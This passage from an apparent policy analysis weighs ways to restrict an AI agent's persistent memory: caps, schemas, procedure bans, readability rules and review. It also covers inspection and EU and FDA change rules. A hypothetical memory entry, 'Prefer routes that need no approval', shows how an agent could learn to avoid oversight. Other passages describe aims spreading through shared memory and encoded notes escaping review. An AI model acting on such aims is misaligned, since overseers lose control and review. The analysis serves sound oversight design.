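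The weight change passes the narrow ban because it isn't code. Whether it passes the broad ban depends on what its 13 numbers do, which nobody can tell by reading them. Morris and colleagues think that small updates like this mostly change a model's style, but a larger update could contain the steps of a task.

The broad ban is best at stopping an agent from getting more reliable at a job with many steps, and the narrow ban is best at stopping it from building new programs on old ones. Neither ban covers memories of facts or aims. The broad ban disrupts regular releases the most, although the log could replace the lost checklist.

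A log contains a good method only if the agent used one at the time, so how well a log replaces a program varies. Suzgun and colleagues also gave GPT-4o its most similar past problems and answers word for word, with no curated notes. It solved 6% of the Game of 24 puzzles this way, and 99% with the stored program. But on the task of filling in missing operators, it scored 100% with the past answers alone.

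### Readability keeps a clear but worrying aim

The readability requirement blocks only the weight change. It allows both the name of a database and the standing aim "Prefer routes that need no approval" because anyone can read them, even though the aim could lead the assistant to avoid oversight.

Dana's preference deserves almost as much attention as the standing aim, though a person reading the two entries would probably worry only about the aim. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) warns that agents can apply what they remember about a user to unrelated tasks. Traits such as being fast or tolerant of risk can silently change approval gates, validation modes and rollback behaviour, which determines whether the agent can undo a failed change. "Dana likes releases to be quick" could therefore make the assistant skip the same approval that the standing aim would.

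Readable aims can also spread between agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists shared memory banks as one way goals and values could pass between copies of a model. If the debugging assistant shared its memory store with an agent that checks code, that agent could pick up the preference for avoiding approval without having had the experiences that led to it.

A readability requirement is best at stopping learning stored in weights and vectors. It allows everything an agent can put into words, which here includes nine of the ten entries. Few everyday tasks suffer much, although the assistant might lose some habits it learned better through weight changes than through text, such as checking its work before it finishes.

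### Human review approves useful skills

The reviewer approves the search program because it is clear, accurate and apparently safe. An engineer can read its 300 bytes in under a minute and see that it only installs libraries and runs builds. The reviewer has no instruction to reject an entry for making the assistant better at its job.

At the reading speed behind HunterJay's estimate, 10,000 tokens in half an hour, the log would take an hour and a half to read and the customer table 45 minutes. A reviewer who read every code would still have to compare it with the customer database to know whether it was right. The verdict on both depends on whether the team accepts a sample or rejects anything too long to check. The weight change fails because a person cannot understand it.

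An engineer could read the standing aim in two ways. It might mean that the assistant shouldn't ask for approval when company policy doesn't require it, which would save time without weakening oversight. It might also mean choosing a riskier method because it avoids approval. To tell which is meant, the reviewer would have to see the tasks that led to the aim, or ask the assistant to name the approvals it wants to avoid.

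Human review is best at stopping entries that are visibly false or dangerous. It misses accurate entries that make an agent more capable, and entries that are harmful only in combination. The assistant's work suffers when it needs a lesson before anyone has approved it, or when a useful record is too long to read. All the verdicts in this column rest on reasoning, because the tests of write review described earlier, including the OWASP benchmark that Help Net Security reported, used planted entries and automatic checks.

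Some products let people review entries only after the agent has stored them. According to *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026), repository owners can review and delete Copilot's memories, which otherwise expire after 28 days. An owner who checked once a week could delete the standing aim, but the agent might already have followed it for several days. Expiry limits the damage from an entry that everyone overlooks, unless the agent learns it again.

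### A cap with a readability requirement

Together, these two restrictions block the log, the customer table and the weight change, and keep the other seven entries. They block different entries here because the cap doesn't count the weight change and both large entries are readable.

The readability requirement also makes the cap tighter, because it rules out notes packed into strings of rare tokens. The cap, in turn, keeps the store short enough that a person could read all of it in six minutes, at the speed used above, and notice entries that were worrying only in combination. This benefit is an inference, and it depends on someone reading the store.

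Nous Research's Hermes Agent already combines the two restrictions by keeping its main notes in text files with a character limit. *Memory System*, a guide to the agent, says the larger file typically holds 8 to 15 entries.

The combination does little to limit the agent's skill, because the checklist, script and search program all remain. The agent stores its procedures as skills, which don't count toward the character limit, and Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes those skills as the way the agent improves itself.

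### A schema with review of exceptions

The software could admit entries that fit the schema and send the rest to a person. The reviewer would not have to read the 5,000 customer codes, because the software can check their format, though not whether they are correct. The reviewer would see the other eight entries.

Adding review makes the schema less strict. If the engineer applied the same standard as before, they would admit the preference, insight, checklist, script and search program. The store would then hold at least seven of the ten entries, compared with two under the schema alone. This makes the store more useful, because the assistant can keep a valuable lesson that the designer didn't foresee.

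The team could keep the schema stricter by letting the reviewer add fields but not free text. For Dana's preference, the reviewer could add a release-speed field with two values, quick and standard. The field wouldn't contain an instruction to skip approval, but it might still lead the assistant to do so.

Even closed fields can store a procedure. Suppose the reviewer saw the insight about order and added a record type for "this step comes before that one", with both steps chosen from a list. Six such records would store the order of the seven-step checklist. Seven steps can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the order takes less than 13 bits.

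The engineer could also limit exceptions by considering only memories that a user explicitly asked the assistant to save. Dash and colleagues distinguish these direct writes from writes where the model decides what to store. Dana's preference may be the only direct write among the eight exceptions, so the engineer would have little to review. But if a colleague asked the assistant to turn its last release into a skill, that would also be a direct write. The restriction would then limit what the assistant learns by itself, but colleagues could still have it save procedures.

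Adding either procedure ban to a schema without exceptions would be redundant, because the schema already blocks everything the ban definitely blocks, as well as the weight change. If exceptions are allowed, a ban becomes useful because the reviewer can use it to decide which ones to refuse. Having a reviewer check only that each admitted database is on the list would also be redundant, because the software already does this. The reviewer would need to check whether the service actually uses that database.

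### A broad procedure ban with no episodes

The broad ban removes the checklist, the script and the search program. Because it removes episodes, it also removes the log, which was a doubtful case, so the assistant can't rebuild the checklist by reading how the last release went. The database fact, Dana's preference, the customer codes and the standing aim remain. Whether the ban removes the insight still depends on the insight's wording, and whether it removes the weight change still depends on what the change does.

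This combination closes the largest gap in the broad ban, but an agent can still work out the order of the steps from facts about what each one requires. The developers would also have to decide whether "Version 2.4 is on all the servers" is a fact or a very short episode.

If the store already had a 2,000-token cap, a ban on episodes would make no difference to this log. It would matter for shorter records, such as the record of the release on 3 March, which takes only about 50 tokens but contains most of a procedure. Adding the narrow ban to the broad one would never change anything, because the broad ban already covers code.

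GitHub Copilot gives a rough idea of what an agent can gain from the entries that remain. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, Copilot stores users' preferences and facts about a repository, and checks each relevant fact against the code it cites before using it. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports that in GitHub's own randomised test, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it didn't.

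That seven-point gain suggests that a memory can still be useful without stored episodes or a skill library. It doesn't show the value of facts alone, because Copilot's fact field also accepts rules like the one about API versions, and a broad ban would exclude some of those rules. The test also didn't compare Copilot with an agent that kept its past runs. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues, agents usually did much better with episodes than with no memory, so the assistant would probably still do considerably worse on recurring releases without episodes.

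## Can an outside inspector check these limits?

The comparison of the ten memories assumed that whoever applied the rules could see all ten. A regulator's inspector starts with only the files the developer hands over, and has to establish both that the entries in them obey the rule and that the agent has no other memory store.

An inspector can use a made-up fact to test for an undeclared store. She tells the debugging assistant that the staging server's name is Heron and confirms that it remembers this in a new session. She then empties the declared store and asks again in another new session. If the assistant still answers "Heron", it kept the name somewhere else. Any other answer doesn't rule out an undeclared store, because the assistant may use one for other things.

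### What software can settle

| Restriction | What the inspector can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Size cap | The number of bytes or tokens in the store | Whether the store was larger last week |
| Schema whitelist | Whether every entry passes the validator | Whether the values are true |
| Procedure ban | A sample of entries, by reading them | Whether an entry counts as a procedure |
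| Readability requirement | Whether entries are text and the weights are the released ones | Whether a person would understand the text |
| Write review | Whether each entry has a dated approval | Whether the reviewer paid attention |

A size cap is the easiest limit to check. If it is set in tokens, it has to name a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because different tokenizers give different counts. One visit shows only that day's size, so to cover the days between visits, the inspector would need a log of past sizes or proof that the software blocks any write that would exceed the cap.

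Two inspectors who run the same schema validator on the same entries will get the same result. They should also check the schema for free-text fields and submit entries that ought to fail, such as a component name with an instruction in it.

Part of the readability requirement can be checked just as mechanically. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file does, so the inspector can compare the hash of the running model's weights with the hash of the released version. A separate adapter wouldn't change that hash, so she also needs a list of every file the software loads. She can test a vector index by rebuilding it from the text. But a format check doesn't show whether a person can understand the text. Base64, a common encoding, turns any file into letters, digits and a few symbols, so a 300-byte program becomes 400 characters of valid text that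 nobody can read. To check for meaning, the inspector could ask an engineer to explain a sample of entries and predict what the assistant will do with them.

When an agent's memory writes are reviewed, the review leaves records that an inspector can check. The inspector can match each entry to an approval, confirm that the stored text is the text that was approved, and confirm that the approval came before the entry was first used. Tripathi and colleagues report 98.6% audit completeness in tests of their policy software. If the gaps fell evenly, an agent making 200 writes a day would leave about three of them without a full record. Even complete records wouldn't show whether the reviewer read what they approved.

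### How consistently can people identify a procedure?

A procedure ban depends on judgement, and two inspectors may disagree. Xu and colleagues give some idea of how often. After two researchers had sorted incidents into the 15 kinds of information that users wanted an assistant to forget, their agreement was $\kappa = 0.83$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two inspectors reached the same $\kappa$ on 1,000 memory entries, and each labelled half of them as procedures. They would agree on 91.5% of the entries, compared with 50% by chance, and disagree on 85. If each labelled only 100 entries as procedures, they would still disagree on about 31 at the same $\kappa$.

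That is probably optimistic, because the two researchers had helped write the categories and met regularly to settle unclear cases. Kinds of personal information may also be easier to tell apart than facts and procedures.

A regulator could reduce the disagreement among inspectors with a cruder definition, such as any entry that names two or more actions in order. But this would catch the record of the 3 March release, which is an episode, and miss the four facts from which the assistant can work out its release checklist.

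### When ordinary work serves as memory

Suppose a rule bars the assistant from storing code in its memory. The assistant writes a release script and commits it to the team's repository, where its colleagues expect to find it. It also writes a wiki page about releases and files a ticket about a cache that needs attention before the next one. A month later, it opens all three as part of the job. It can do this without trying to evade the rule, because a good engineer would do the same.

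Some work products convey a lesson without stating it. For example, the assistant could add an automated test that fails if the database is out of date. Any later session that ran the tests in the wrong order would learn the right order from the failure.

Safety software can also encourage an agent to leave something that a later session can read. The system that Tripathi and colleagues propose does this when an agent has used much of its budget without producing anything lasting. It narrows the agent's permitted actions towards saving a draft, file, record or partial result, so that the budget isn't spent on work that disappears.

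How much a rule covers depends on how it defines memory. The definition could include only the store the developer names as memory, everything the agent wrote in earlier sessions, or everything the agent can read.

| Item | Named store | Everything it wrote | Everything it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in the memory folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Script the assistant committed to the repository | No | Yes | Yes |
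| The assistant's wiki page or ticket | No | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague's release guide | No | No | Yes |
| A public manual | No | No | Yes |

Limiting only the named store is the least burdensome option and the easiest to inspect. It is also the easiest limit to avoid, since a developer can move a folder out of the store or call it a workspace. Hermes Agent's skills already sit outside its character limits, for ordinary design reasons.

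Applying the limits to everything the agent wrote would close most of that gap, but a coding agent's work consists largely of stored code. Under a code ban, the assistant couldn't reopen its own script to fix a bug. Under a 25 KB cap, an assistant that committed 300 lines a day, at 40 bytes a line, would run out of room on the third day. The rule could let the agent read its own work when a task requires it, but then somebody has to judge what each task requires. The inspector would also have to know who wrote what. A repository records the author of each line, but it names Dana if the assistant works under Dana's account. A colleague might also rewrite half of the wiki page or paste the assistant's advice into their own guide.

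If memory means everything the agent can read, the rule restricts access to information in general. The assistant would lose manuals and colleagues' guides, which it didn't learn from its own experience, and an ordinary repository would exceed the cap before the assistant had done any work. This definition makes sense only for sealed jobs, in which a developer gives the agent a fresh copy of its environment for each task, passes the results to people and deletes the copy. That would suit a one-off calculation, but an assistant that maintains a codebase has to see last week's changes.

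A workable compromise is to apply the content rules to the named store and log everything the agent writes elsewhere. Tripathi and colleagues treat memory updates, new tickets and database writes all as actions that need permission and leave evidence. Logs of what the assistant wrote and later read would let an inspector see it learning from its own wiki page. They wouldn't prevent this, but they would show whether the limits on the store still mattered.

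A rule against self-improvement needs a definition too. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition of recursive self-improvement covers a system's architecture, training process and underlying code. It doesn't list stored notes, so an inspector using it would have to decide whether a script that the assistant saved and now runs at every release has become part of its underlying code.

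### Measuring the agent instead of its files

An inspector could avoid some of these arguments by testing what the agent does. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes ways to measure how far a modification has changed a general-purpose model, to help decide whether the modified model legally counts as a new one. One way is to compare the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Another is to measure the change indirectly, based on how the developer altered the model.

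The direct comparison would also work for an agent whose weights haven't changed. The inspector could run the assistant as it was at release and as it is now on the same tasks, and the rule could limit the difference.

When the inspector sets up the comparison, she must again decide what counts as the assistant's memory. If she empties only the named store, the assistant's old scripts stay in the repository and help both versions, so the test understates what it has learned. If she restores the whole repository to its state at release, she also removes what colleagues have added since, so the test overstates it. She could run both comparisons to get a rough range, but only for the skills her tasks test.

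### The EU's exception for systems that keep learning

Two existing legal models require developers to describe future changes to a product before it goes on sale. Both cover products that change after approval, though neither was designed for agents that keep notes.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for high-risk systems such as those that rank job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

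The exception doesn't depend on changes to the model's weights. *Recital 128*, in the Commission's edition, explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is a fair description of an agent that consults its notes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, also lists revised system prompts and agent scaffolding (the software around the model) among the changes that may alter a system's risks. In one example, an employer adjusts a recruiting tool's scoring weights through a settings page, and the risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed. A note that loads in every session could have the same effect.

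Suppose that recruiting tool had persistent memory. The provider could state in advance that it will record how many applicants each shop interviewed and hired, and show how these numbers may affect the tool's rankings. If the tool then stored the insight that applicants who live far away tend to quit, the provider would have trouble arguing that it had foreseen the change.

The same insight raises a problem under *Article 15*, also in the Commission's edition. Paragraph 4 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as cycles in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. If a tool stopped recommending applicants who live far away, few of them would be hired, so the tool would collect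 little evidence against its own rule. But the provision targets bias, so it wouldn't prevent an accurate lesson from making the tool far more capable.

As a model for limiting what an agent learns, the Act has other weaknesses:

- The provider largely checks itself. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, Article 43 prescribes internal control, with no outside assessor.
- The provider decides how broad the initial assessment is. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad assessment leaves fewer later changes that need a new one. A provider might try to list "lessons relevant to the task" as a planned change.
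- General-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. A coding assistant would probably fall into this gap.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the AI Act, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission notes that the regulation changed Article 43 but that the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the changes, so a developer who wants to use the exception would need to check the current wording. According to CERRE, the Omnibus deal also postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

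### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) involves an outside reviewer from the start. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022. The details are in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

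1. A description of each planned modification, including its expected effect on performance.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The 2024 edition recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications, each tied to a test. A plan may include changes that software makes automatically, but the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these changes. If devices will adapt differently at different hospitals, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify the differences. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

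A similar plan for the debugging assistant could let it reorder its four listed repairs by how often each has worked. Four repairs have 24 possible orders, so the developer could test every one before release. If the assistant kept a separate order for each of 64 components, there would be 1,536 cases to test, provided that the order for one component didn't affect another. The inspector would then know in advance every behaviour that this part of the memory could produce. With a 200-character text field, the developer couldn't test every possible entry. Approval in advance therefore suits a schema with closed values much better than a size cap or a readability requirement, because both of those allow lessons that nobody has listed.

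For free text, the FDA's protocol is the more useful part, because the FDA approves the testing method before anyone knows the result. A regulator could require each batch of new entries to pass a test on a fixed set of tasks before the agent used it, and the developer would have to prevent the agent from accessing those tasks.

The acceptance criteria would also need an upper limit on performance. The FDA wants modifications to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, so it normally welcomes large improvements. A limit on learning would have to reject some batches because the agent had become too good at something. The EU's exception, like the FDA's plans, is meant to let products improve without a new assessment each time.

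Approving each system separately can also miss effects that spread between them. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. An update within the first system's approved plan makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the other systems' developers tested them on the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed them. Agents that share a memory could affect one another in the same way, so a plan for one agent would need to list the others that read its entries.

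Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not have one of these plans, according to a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 and described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Those devices usually have a narrow purpose and a known kind of input, so their makers should find future changes easier to list than the developer of a general-purpose agent would.
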